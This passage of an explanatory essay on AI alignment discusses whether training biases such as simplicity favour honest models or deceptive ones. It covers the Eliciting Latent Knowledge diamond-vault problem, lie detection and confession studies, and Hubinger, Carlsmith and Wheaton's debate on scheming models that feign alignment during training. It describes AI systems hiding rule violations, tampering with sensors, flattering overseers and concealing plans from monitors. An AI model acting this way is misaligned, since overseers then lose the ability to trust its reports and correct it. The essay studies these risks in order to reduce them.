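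The same two pressures affect which objective the model has. A substitute that is shorter to describe or quicker to compute than the intended objective has an advantage if it leads to similar behaviour in training. Hubinger and his co-authors compared this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care about things like food and pain. A baby can detect pain immediately, but it would struggle to work out how each action affects how many descendants it will have.

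This paper treated description length and speed as possible biases of the training process, and researchers could ask which models each bias would favour. Later examples of this reasoning include the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Hubinger's 2022 talk and Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. Unlike the earlier work on ideal inductors, the argument now depended on gradient descent resembling a simplicity prior, at least roughly.

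### Would minimal circuits be safer?

If the danger comes from penalizing computation too little, an obvious remedy is to penalize it more. Xu argues that the speed prior should help because the inhabitants of a simulated universe need a very long time before they can make useful predictions, although a universe with very fast inhabitants might still outweigh the alternatives. A circuit prior is stricter still, because every step of the universe's history would need its own gates.

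In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could still contain a hidden optimizer with its own goals. The intuitive argument against this is that the hidden optimizer has to use some gates to work out that solving the problem serves its goal, and a circuit that solved the problem directly wouldn't need those gates.

Hubinger's 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* index, addresses the question. Xu summarizes Hubinger's key insight as the idea that a fast program can run other programs that are not as fast as they could be. Suppose the quickest way to solve a classification problem is to search for a suitable neural network and then run it. Ensuring that the search finds the fastest network would take extra time, perhaps more than that network would save. In that case, the quickest overall procedure would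 use a slower network, whose wasted computation could include reasoning about some other goal.

This is a good reason to doubt that penalizing computation always removes hidden optimizers. It is much weaker evidence that hidden optimizers would be common, because it gives no reason to expect the slower network to have a harmful goal.

After someone called the simplicity prior good news for alignment, an online commenter who appears to be Hubinger responded that essentially all of their own hope about the biases of neural networks rests on those biases *not* being like an actual simplicity prior. The commenter cited Xu's essay for the theoretical case and Hubinger's 2022 talk for real networks. The first person replied that they had never meant Solomonoff's prior, and would be shocked if the bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. So neither was relying on networks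 to resemble Solomonoff's prior, and much of their disagreement came from using "simplicity" differently.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Zach Furman's January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends a much closer connection between networks and the ideal inductor. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical form of program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs. He says many researchers at leading AI companies already have similar intuitions. The essay opens with an exchange from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4.5, in which Sam Altman asked why unsupervised learning works. The researcher Daniel Selsam answered "compression" and described Solomonoff induction as the ideal intelligence.

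Furman's clearest example is a small network that learns to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock. It is trained on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorizes these but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the remaining pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100%. Researchers examined the weights and found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding them as angles. Memorization and adding angles fit the training data equally well, so something other than fit must have favoured adding angles. Furman attributes this preference to weight decay, but isn't sure how far that explanation extends to other networks.

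Networks that classify photographs also seem to build complex operations out of simpler ones. In one such network, InceptionV1, researchers found a dog-head detector that takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its simplest detectors, such as those for edges, to recognize many kinds of object. Furman takes this as a sign of something like a program, since programs stay short by reusing parts.

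A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues offers further support. They trained the same kind of image classifier on real labels and on random ones. It could memorize the random labels almost perfectly, yet it generalized well when the labels were real. Furman explains this by arguing that a short program can account for real labels but not for random ones, so a search that prefers short programs will generalize only when the labels are real. A preference for short programs would explain the result, but so would any other bias that suits natural images, such as a preference for smooth functions.

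Furman acknowledges that the examples show only that networks *can* learn compact algorithms. They could be exceptions, and researchers understand very few networks this completely. Most networks look messy inside. Furman replies that a working program can look messy to someone with the wrong tools, and compares this to neuroscientists trying to understand a games console by measuring its transistors one at a time. That may be right, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because failing to find a program is then only weak evidence against it.

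There is also no agreed definition of what it means for a network to contain a program. Programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can change everything a program does. But a network's weights are continuous, so they can change gradually from implementing one algorithm to implementing another, with no obvious point where the first stops and the second begins. The definition can't depend only on a network's outputs, because Furman wants to count a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113 and the trigonometric method as different programs, even though they give the same answers. He hopes that singular learning theory, which studies how much the weights can change without affecting what the network does, will help supply a definition.

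The other large gap is how gradient descent could find short programs. Each step uses only local information about how the loss changes, while even the faster approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time. In the discussion below the essay, Furman accepts that gradient descent and Solomonoff induction must differ in some cases. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. A large enough network could store such a function in its weights, and an ideal Bayesian learner would identify it fairly quickly from examples. Gradient descent can't do this in any practical amount of time, because a training run that did would also break the cryptography that relies on these functions.

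Furman is most confident about networks that learn from labelled examples or by predicting text. He believes the hypothesis also holds for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but says he has thought about that less.

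## Eliciting knowledge: the honest reporter and the simulated human

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes in a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges and carries it out.

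Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to get that video right, a predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally. Christiano and his co-authors call this latent knowledge, and they ask how developers could train a network to report it.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on questions whose answers people know. For example, they could let a weaker AI run the vault, so that tampering is easy to spot. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when a more capable AI runs the vault.

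### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose the predictor and the human judges both reason with networks of linked variables, but use different variables. The predictor has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The judges have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions by reading off what the model represents as true. In this example, it finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator answers by predicting what a human judge would believe. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude.

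Christiano's post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a useful notation for this. Let $s$ be a possible course of events in the human's model of the world, and let $O(s)$ be what the human would observe if it happened. After observing $\omega$, an ideal human answers question $q$ with

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}(q, P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)),$$

where the function Answer turns beliefs into words. A human simulator computes this expression. A direct translator can use the same function, but it gets the beliefs by applying a translation $T$ to the predictor's internal state $z$, so it computes $\text{Answer}(q, T(z))$.

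The two reporters agree on every question that people can answer correctly. If the system swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. They get the same training score unless some of the labels are wrong, in which case the simulator scores higher because it reproduces human mistakes.

### Which reporter is shorter?

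Under the simplicity idealization, training would produce whichever reporter takes fewer bits to describe. Both reporters use the same predictor, so its length doesn't affect the comparison. The simulator also needs a model of the human, including how people draw conclusions from what they see. The translator instead needs a map from the predictor's concepts to ours. The length of the human model depends only on the human, while the length of the map depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones.

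To illustrate how easily the ranking can change, suppose, with invented numbers, that the training questions involve 1,000 human concepts and a model of the human takes 50,000 bits.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar concepts (10 bits each to translate) | 10,000 | 50,000 | Translator, by 40,000 bits |
| Foreign concepts (100 bits each) | 100,000 | 50,000 | Simulator, by 50,000 bits |
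| Familiar concepts, and a model of humans that the reporter can reuse | 10,000 | 1,000 | Simulator, by 9,000 bits |

If the predictor has no model of humans that the simulator can reuse, the translator is simpler as long as the average concept takes fewer than 50 bits to translate. If the predictor does contain such a model, the simulator needs only 1,000 bits to find it and connect it to the question, so the translator is simpler only if it averages less than one bit per concept. A predictor that forecasts events among people well will probably contain a detailed model of them, so the second case matters a lot.

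The translator's lead in the first row also depends on accurate labels. If each reporter assigns 99% probability to the answer it rates more likely on a yes-or-no question, each mislabelled example favours the simulator by about 6.6 bits. About 6,000 such examples would cancel a lead of 40,000 bits.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that fails in even one plausible situation. They show that a bias towards short descriptions doesn't guarantee honesty, but they don't claim that training will usually produce the simulator, or estimate how often it would.

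Many machine learning researchers expect training to produce honest models. In his 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimists he had talked to over seven years expected to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. They hope that "answer as well as you can" is a natural rule to learn, since the model already has to understand the world. Christiano worries that "predict what a human would say" is also a natural rule, especially for a model whose main task already involves predicting people.

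### Making the translator's length pay for itself

Christiano also sketched a way to remove the simulator's advantage in the last row of the table. Suppose the model of the world takes $N$ bits, with $N$ around a trillion. Adding an honest output takes 10,000 bits, and adding one that predicts human answers takes 1,000. An ordinary simplicity prior favours the human-predicting output, because the total is $N + 1{,}000$ bits rather than $N + 10{,}000$.

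His method would learn both outputs in two stages. The first stage specifies both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions. Most possible models of people would break this condition, because the simulated people would use words incorrectly. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ satisfies it, the condition saves 10,000 bits and the total is

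$$(N/2 + 11{,}000) + (N/2 - 10{,}000) = N + 1{,}000.$$

Learning both outputs now takes no more complexity than learning the human-predicting output alone. To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding examples in which a careful investigation had caught people's mistakes, so that predicting their ordinary answers would no longer fit the data. He doubted many of the specifics would hold up. The follow-up post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and fixes only some of them.

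### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Developers could also add a penalty to the reporter's training loss. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should then find whichever has the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and looked for a counterexample to each.

Penalising complexity, through weight decay or by stopping training early, might favour the translator if it is simpler. A predictor with very foreign concepts, as in the second row of the table, is a counterexample. Developers could shorten the translator by training a separate reporter for each narrow topic. A question that involves ten familiar concepts would then need only 100 bits of translation, while the simulator might still need most of its model of the human. But this doesn't remove the problem, because if the predictor reasons about fields and atoms, even "How many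 people are in the room?" could take an enormous number of bits to translate.

**Computation time.** A limit on computation might favour the translator, because it can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a human simulator has to reason through everything a person would infer from the video. But looking things up can also be slow. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables and a question depends on one in a million of them, the translator has to read ten million variables.

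Which reporter is faster depends on how hard the training questions are. If people's inferences are easy enough to reproduce exactly, the simulator's running time stays fixed however large the predictor becomes, so translation is slower once the predictor is large enough. If they are too hard to reproduce exactly, the simulator keeps needing more time to improve its answers, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. Hard questions don't always help, because both reporters might fail on some of them, such as decoding an encrypted message. Translation also has to save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could take. Christiano and colleagues thought this penalty was more promising than the others they had considered until then, because a well-chosen set of questions might still make it work. Developers would add the penalty deliberately, so it doesn't depend on ordinary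 training favouring fast computation.

The video is the last thing the predictor calculates. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated where the diamond is, but a simulator seems to need the finished video. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce the variables it reads. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has calculated whether the theft happens. A reporter that answers at that point uses less computation but wrongly says the diamond is safe.

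Developers could penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which makes sense for only one predictor. A simulator reads just the actions and the video, so it would work with many. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This might take few extra bits, because a huge predictor can have a short description. For instance, a simulation of physics may track vast numbers of atoms that all follow the same laws.

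People could check the reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers across situations. If two situations are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only where it is visible, something is probably wrong. A simulator might still pass this check by giving the answers a human would give where people can verify them, and inventing a coherent world for everything else.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related idea, rewarding reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state. The center found a counterexample to this idea too. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would change whenever the state changed, without being any more accurate.

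### A better circuit prior

Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton tried to repair the penalty on flexible reporters. They first found an even cheaper way around the original version, in which the simulator checks only the predictor's size and not its contents. They then proposed a replacement based on a circuit prior, which counts gates. Write $c$ for the number of gates, $f$ for the reporter and $M$ for the predictor. The cost of a reporter is then roughly

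$$c(f) + c(M) - \min\{c(M') : f \text{ works with } M'\}.$$

The last term is the size of the smallest predictor that would still let the reporter answer the training questions correctly. A translator relies on answers the predictor has already computed, so Hubinger and Woolverton argue that this smallest predictor is usually $M$ itself. The last two terms then cancel, leaving only the translator's own gates. A simulator needs only the part of the predictor that models humans, so its total also includes the size of the rest of the predictor.

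Suppose the predictor has 110 million gates, 10 million of which model humans. If translation takes 150 million gates and simulation takes 80 million, an ordinary circuit prior favours the simulator. Under the new prior, the simulator's total rises to $80 + 110 - 10 = 180$ million gates, so the prior favours the translator. It would favour the simulator again if translation took more than 180 million gates.

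The memorizing trick no longer helps, because every predictor gate the simulator checks adds one gate to the simulator and saves only one gate elsewhere. Hubinger and Woolverton could not rule out a more efficient check that identifies the whole predictor from a few of its gates. They presented the prior as an improvement rather than a solution, and left open how to implement it for real networks.

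### Models with deliberate errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule counted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

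The researchers then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. This is much like the choice between a translator and a simulator.

The probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method gave a true statement a higher score than a false one 79% of the time. The figure was 53% for a probe that followed Bob's errors and 87% for one trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

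This is encouraging evidence for honest reporters, though it comes from an easy case. The questions used familiar human concepts, and the models had probably learned most of the answers before the researchers added Bob's errors. A linear probe is also too simple to contain its own model of a human, so it could act as a human simulator only if the network had already calculated what a human would say.

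Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that flags unusual internal activity without identifying the correct answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the diamond problem. Developers might not need a full translation if they can notice when a reassuring video has an unusual cause.

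Also in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. The strong models usually did better than their weak supervisors but worse than strong models trained on correct labels, so they didn't learn to imitate every error. But simulating the supervisor may have been unusually difficult in these experiments, because a weak model's errors may be harder to predict than a human's and the strong models weren't already good at predicting their supervisors.

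### Looking for truth without labels

If labels from people favour a human simulator, developers could try not using labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled questions and searched for answers that made sense together. Their method scores a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

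where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its proposed label and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from the others. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score.

This method worked as well as training on correct labels on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. A reporter that imitated those people would have done much worse. Distinguishing the truth from an expert's opinion would be harder, because the two agree on almost every question in these tests.

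The method also has a limit. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the pretrained model connected good poems with the sun.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that searching for the most coherent set of answers amounts to penalizing description length, with the pretrained model supplying the code. The description of a set of answers $\pi$ is $-\log_2 P(\pi)$ bits long, where $P(\pi)$ is the probability the pretrained model gives to all the answers together. Wen and colleagues' method optimizes a close variant of this. Whether it finds the truth therefore depends on whether the truth has a short description for a model trained on a lot of human writing. Such a model will have short descriptions for many true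 statements, but probably also for what people tend to believe.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on data where a feature other than truth stands out. They showed models from the Llama 3.1 family pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

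In another test, the researchers used these methods to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Training on easy questions with known answers didn't reliably solve the problem. These methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, and a character's opinion is more prominent than tense or punctuation. The human simulator is therefore a realistic worry, although the tests didn't involve a model trained to predict its own judges.

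### Training models to report on themselves

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes something closer to the reporter in the vault. After completing a task, the model writes a second output, a "confession", about whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers added this step to 25% of GPT-5's training tasks. Another language model judged each confession, and GPT-5 earned its reward for accuracy even if it admitted to breaking a rule.

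The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it only 4.4% of the time. Its confessions became more accurate during training, while its main answers got better at fooling a weak judge. OpenAI argues that a reward for honesty alone is harder to exploit than one that also covers style, helpfulness and correctness. The results support this for violations a judge can recognize. They don't show what the model would report about a violation its judge would miss, which is where a translator and a simulator would differ.

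Other researchers train models to hide something and then try to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to act on the knowledge that its user was female while denying that it knew. Their most effective techniques involved writing the start of a revealing answer and letting the model continue. Anthropic researchers tested simpler methods in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. By one summary, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, and models trained to lie could often still identify their own lies when asked separately.

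It is less clear how well such methods work on new kinds of lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a model trained to give false answers may no longer represent the truth, leaving no hidden belief to recover. The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed that their beliefs differed from what they told the user. The researchers had also tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie, and these detectors transferred poorly to the 13 trained models. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that the models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies.

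Varied training data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes a test in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. Many lie-detection probes failed this test, but one trained on every type of truthfulness in the study did about as well on each type as the best specialized probe. Developers can collect such varied data only for questions they can check, so they would still rely on the probe's inductive bias for the rest.

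## Goal selection: is a scheming model the simplest one?

Throughout training, a schemer can behave exactly like a model with the intended goal, just as a reporter that predicts human beliefs can give the same answers as an honest one. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives two arguments that training will produce a schemer by default. One is that a schemer is the simplest kind of model with a perfect score.

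### Three ways to behave perfectly

Hubinger compares three kinds of model using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, perhaps mathematics, but he follows the Bible exactly to stay out of hell.

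A model like Jesus has the intended goal built in, so its weights contain a full description of what the developers want. A model like Luther has a pointer, a short instruction to find out what the developers want and do that. If this model discovers that it misunderstood them, it changes its behaviour. A model like Pascal is a schemer. Hubinger calls these models "internally aligned", "corrigibly aligned" and "deceptively aligned", respectively.

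Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that a built-in goal is clearly different from a pointer. A model that wants gold coins presumably has a concept of gold coins in its picture of the world, so its goal could count as a pointer too. Hubinger told Carlsmith that the real comparison is only between pointers and schemers, and that he includes the built-in goal because many people expect it and he wants to argue that it is unrealistic.

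Carlsmith also noticed that the list has no obvious place for a model that wants reward. Hubinger replied that the case he cares about most is a model whose goal points to human approval, which makes it a sycophant. So even if the simplicity argument for schemers fails, training may still produce a model with a goal its developers didn't intend.

### The argument from simplicity

The argument has four premises.

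1. Training covers so many situations that a model needs to understand fully what the developers want to get a perfect score.
2. Among the models with perfect scores, training picks the simplest.
3. Each of these models consists of a world model, an optimization procedure for making plans, and a goal. Only the goals differ in length.
4. The shortest goal that leads to scheming is shorter than the shortest goal that leads a model to do what the developers want for its own sake.

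Hubinger defends the first premise with the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Developers can fix this by moving the coin. Enough training examples like this should eliminate every model that misunderstands the task, but they can't eliminate a schemer, because it knows where the developers want it to go and goes there.

The second premise idealizes training as a simplicity prior. Hubinger grants that simplicity is only part of the real inductive bias. He also considers a bias toward speed, which counts against schemers because they have to work out why they should cooperate. But he doubts that developers could rely on it without making their models worse.

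Since only the goals differ, the fourth premise decides the result. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, such as paperclips, stamps or gold coins, provided that it extends far enough into the future to give the model a reason to get through training unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that "as many gold coins as possible, for ever" takes 40 bits. The schemer is then 10 bits longer than a model with the intended goal if that goal takes 30 bits, but 960 bits shorter if it takes 1,000. Hubinger argues that the schemer's goal doesn't get longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, so at some point the schemer becomes the simpler model.

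This is also why he worries less about models that only predict text. Predicting the next word is a simple goal, and he and his co-authors later suggested that it may be about as simple as the simplest long-term goal.

### Does a network have a separate goal?

Hubinger divides models into three parts because this makes them concrete enough to analyse. He doesn't necessarily expect real models to divide so neatly, but hopes the conclusion will carry over to messier systems. When someone asked which of the three kinds people are, he answered that they are a mixture, and that machine learning will probably be a mess too.

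In a messy network, goals and skills may be mixed together, leaving no separate goal to measure. Carlsmith suggests that this messiness could also favour the intended goal. If two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, one for love of it and the other for a large payment that he will spend on paperclips, the first will probably develop better habits and a better eye for bricks. Similarly, if a model's goals and skills are mixed together, one that cares about the task itself could score higher than a schemer. Carlsmith calls this speculative and doesn't give it much weight.

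### The price of a pointer

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks because, under the first premise, every surviving model already understands what the developers want. The intended goal only has to point to a concept the model already has, as in Carlsmith's example of honesty.

Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The 20 bits are an address, which is the same length whether the concept takes 100 bits to define or 10,000. Carlsmith makes a more generous calculation with $2^{50}$ concepts, or about a million billion, for which an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per address on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

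Schemers could still have a small advantage, because a schemer has many goals to choose from and some may take fewer bits to point to than the intended goal. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts with the intended goal at position 12,634. If any of the first 100 concepts would make a good goal for a schemer, pointing to it takes about 7 bits, compared with about 14 for the intended goal.

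Whether a 7-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only by leaving more parameters free for earning reward, even 50 parameters are negligible. But if training draws models from something like the Solomonoff prior, being 7 bits simpler makes the schemer 128 times as likely, and being 50 bits simpler makes it about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith's calculation therefore answers the first version of the argument well, but not the second.

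The second version has a different weakness, in that other small differences would matter just as much. A schemer's description has to specify that its goal extends into the distant future, which could easily take a few bits. The schemer also has to match the competing model's score almost exactly, since a 1% difference in the probability of each correct output would cancel 7 bits after about 500 examples. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so even the sign of the total is uncertain.

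Hubinger also thinks the size of the gap matters. He describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater", meaning they have to add that much pressure towards a good model to overcome the bias towards schemers. Ten bits might be manageable, but 10,000 could mean redesigning the training process. He guesses that checking a model's written reasoning would contribute about two bits, because a schemer that hides its plans is only slightly more complicated than one that writes them down. He wouldn't say how large the gap is, but he would be surprised if it were as small as one or two bits in either direction.

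### Does a schemer need the same pointer?

A commenter on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* raised a more direct objection. A schemer, like an honest model, has to aim at what the developers want, at least temporarily. Its plan is something like "to get gold coins later, I should do *that* now", and "that" has to refer to something in its world model. If the world model already contains such a reference, an honest model could use it as its goal with almost no added complexity. If it doesn't, the schemer has to add one and loses its simplicity advantage.

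Hubinger answers that the schemer can work out the reference at run time. He distinguishes a network's weights, which training fixes, from its activations, the temporary values it calculates for each input. A schemer's weights only need to contain its own goal and general knowledge about the world. From these it can deduce that it should find out what the developers want and do it. The deduction takes time but doesn't lengthen the description. An honest model can't deduce its goal from another goal, so its pointer has to be in the weights.

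The commenter replied that an honest model could save bits in the same way. "Do what the training process rewards" is a short goal, and a model could work out the details at run time just as a schemer does.

After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter came to agree with him about the case where only simplicity matters. The world model would then be as short as possible, and might contain little more than the laws of physics. It would have no ready-made concept of honesty or of a training process for a goal to point to. A non-scheming model's goal would have to spell out the developers' wishes in full, while a schemer could have a goal that is simple in terms of physics and derive everything else.

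This makes the argument consistent, but it describes a system very unlike a neural network. Deriving human wishes from physics would take an enormous amount of computation, much like simulating the universes in the malign-prior argument. Language models do a limited amount of computation for each word and store a huge number of human concepts in their weights. Hubinger's reply therefore works much better for an ideal simplicity prior than for the networks that developers actually train.

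### Would the simplest goal be about hydrogen?

Carlsmith also asks what kind of goal the argument predicts. If training selects strongly for simple goals and the route to the final model doesn't matter, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with it, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them goals more closely related to their training, such as collecting gold objects of every kind.

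A defender could say that gold would be simpler than hydrogen for this model because training makes relevant concepts easier to point to. But then training should also make the intended goal easier to point to, since nothing is more relevant during training than what the developers reward.

Strong selection for simplicity is also in tension with the usual motive for scheming. A schemer is supposed to cooperate so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, cooperating won't protect the goal. Hubinger suggested that a model might cooperate anyway, in case it is already the model that the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith answered that a model would have no reason to think it was the favoured one if it could tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

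### When the order of learning decides

Hubinger's second argument applies if training is path dependent, and it doesn't assume that training finds the simplest model. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards the view that training is not very path dependent, but he thought both possibilities were plausible and that schemers were the likely result in either case.

The argument starts with a model that has learned proxies, rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as a gold-coin detector that sometimes makes mistakes. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time, because each brings diminishing returns. Hubinger expects the knowledge to improve faster, since most of the early gains on a hard task come from understanding the world. Eventually the model knows more about what its developers want than its proxies reflect. It could then score higher if training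 connected this knowledge to its actions.

One way to make the connection is to replace the proxies with a pointer. Hubinger thinks this is slow, because many pointers are nearly right and each mistake reduces the reward. He compares the model to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule usually works, but a duckling that sees a person first will follow the person, and learning more about ducks won't change that. Similarly, a model might point to whatever the head of the company says when the developers meant something else.

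The other way is to keep the proxies and extend them into the future. A model that wants gold coins in the current task becomes one that wants gold coins for ever. If it already understands training, it can work out that it should cooperate now and collect coins later. Hubinger considers this a small change with a large and immediate benefit, because the model starts using everything it knows about the developers' wishes. After that, its goal has no effect on its score, so training has little reason to change it. (A third route, in which the proxies become perfect before the model understands training, would give a model with the intended goal built in. He thinks this is very unlikely unless the goal is simple.)

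Carlsmith finds this story fairly worrying but sees two problems. The first is that gradient descent changes the weights in tiny steps, and it follows a direction only if the first steps already increase reward. A model that wants coins for ever might get more reward in training, but one that wants them for only slightly longer than the current task might not. The second is that training also pushes a model towards the intended goal from the beginning. A model that wants round gold objects may need a smaller change to want gold coins than to become a schemer. However, so many goals could lead to scheming that one of them may be close to the model's existing goals.

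The commenter who objected about pointers also suggested that a model probably learns what its developers want *because* this knowledge helps it choose actions. The knowledge would then be connected to its behaviour from the start, and the gap that Hubinger describes might never appear.

### The case that scheming is unlikely

David Wheaton also thinks the order of learning is decisive, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In an entry for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, he put the chance of scheming at under 1% for transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale). He assumes that developers will train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it with human feedback on many different tasks.

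Wheaton argues that a schemer needs four things: goals, long-term concern, an understanding of what the developers want, and knowledge that it is in training. Predicting text should teach a model what it means to follow directions within ethical limits well before it has long-term goals. Developers can also tell it what they want in a prompt. When fine-tuning then includes cases where a proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions, the easiest correction is to make the model pursue a concept it already has.

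He adds an argument about gradients. A model needs both long-term goals and knowledge of training to scheme, so a small step towards either one brings no benefit from scheming while the other is missing.

The point about text prediction strongly undermines Hubinger's assumption that a model starts with crude proxies and learns what people want much later. The point about gradients is weaker, because although the benefits of scheming won't produce either ingredient from nothing, a model could acquire both for other reasons. Carlsmith expects companies to train models for long and ambitious tasks because such models are useful, and he notes that a model trained on text may already be close to understanding its own situation. Wheaton agrees that companies will train for long-term goals, but expects them to start with shorter ones, which would leave time for the intended goal to take hold. He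 also limits his argument to areas with plenty of pretraining data. A figure below 1% seems too confident when it depends on so many assumptions about how companies will behave.

The three writers' estimates are hard to compare because they apply to different situations.

| Writer | Chance of scheming | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | About 80% | Reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to transformative AI |
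| Hubinger | About 30% | Language modelling in the style of GPT is the first route |
| Carlsmith | About 25% | A goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, that understands its situation and has had text training and human feedback on long real-world tasks |
| Wheaton | Under 1% | Transformative AI from text training and human feedback |

Hubinger gave his numbers off the top of his head, and Carlsmith says his are gut estimates. Simplicity contributes very little to Carlsmith's 25%. He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the disadvantage of their extra reasoning outweighs this advantage, and that both could be too small to matter. He worries more about the variety of goals that could lead to scheming.

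### Simplicity as one prior among several

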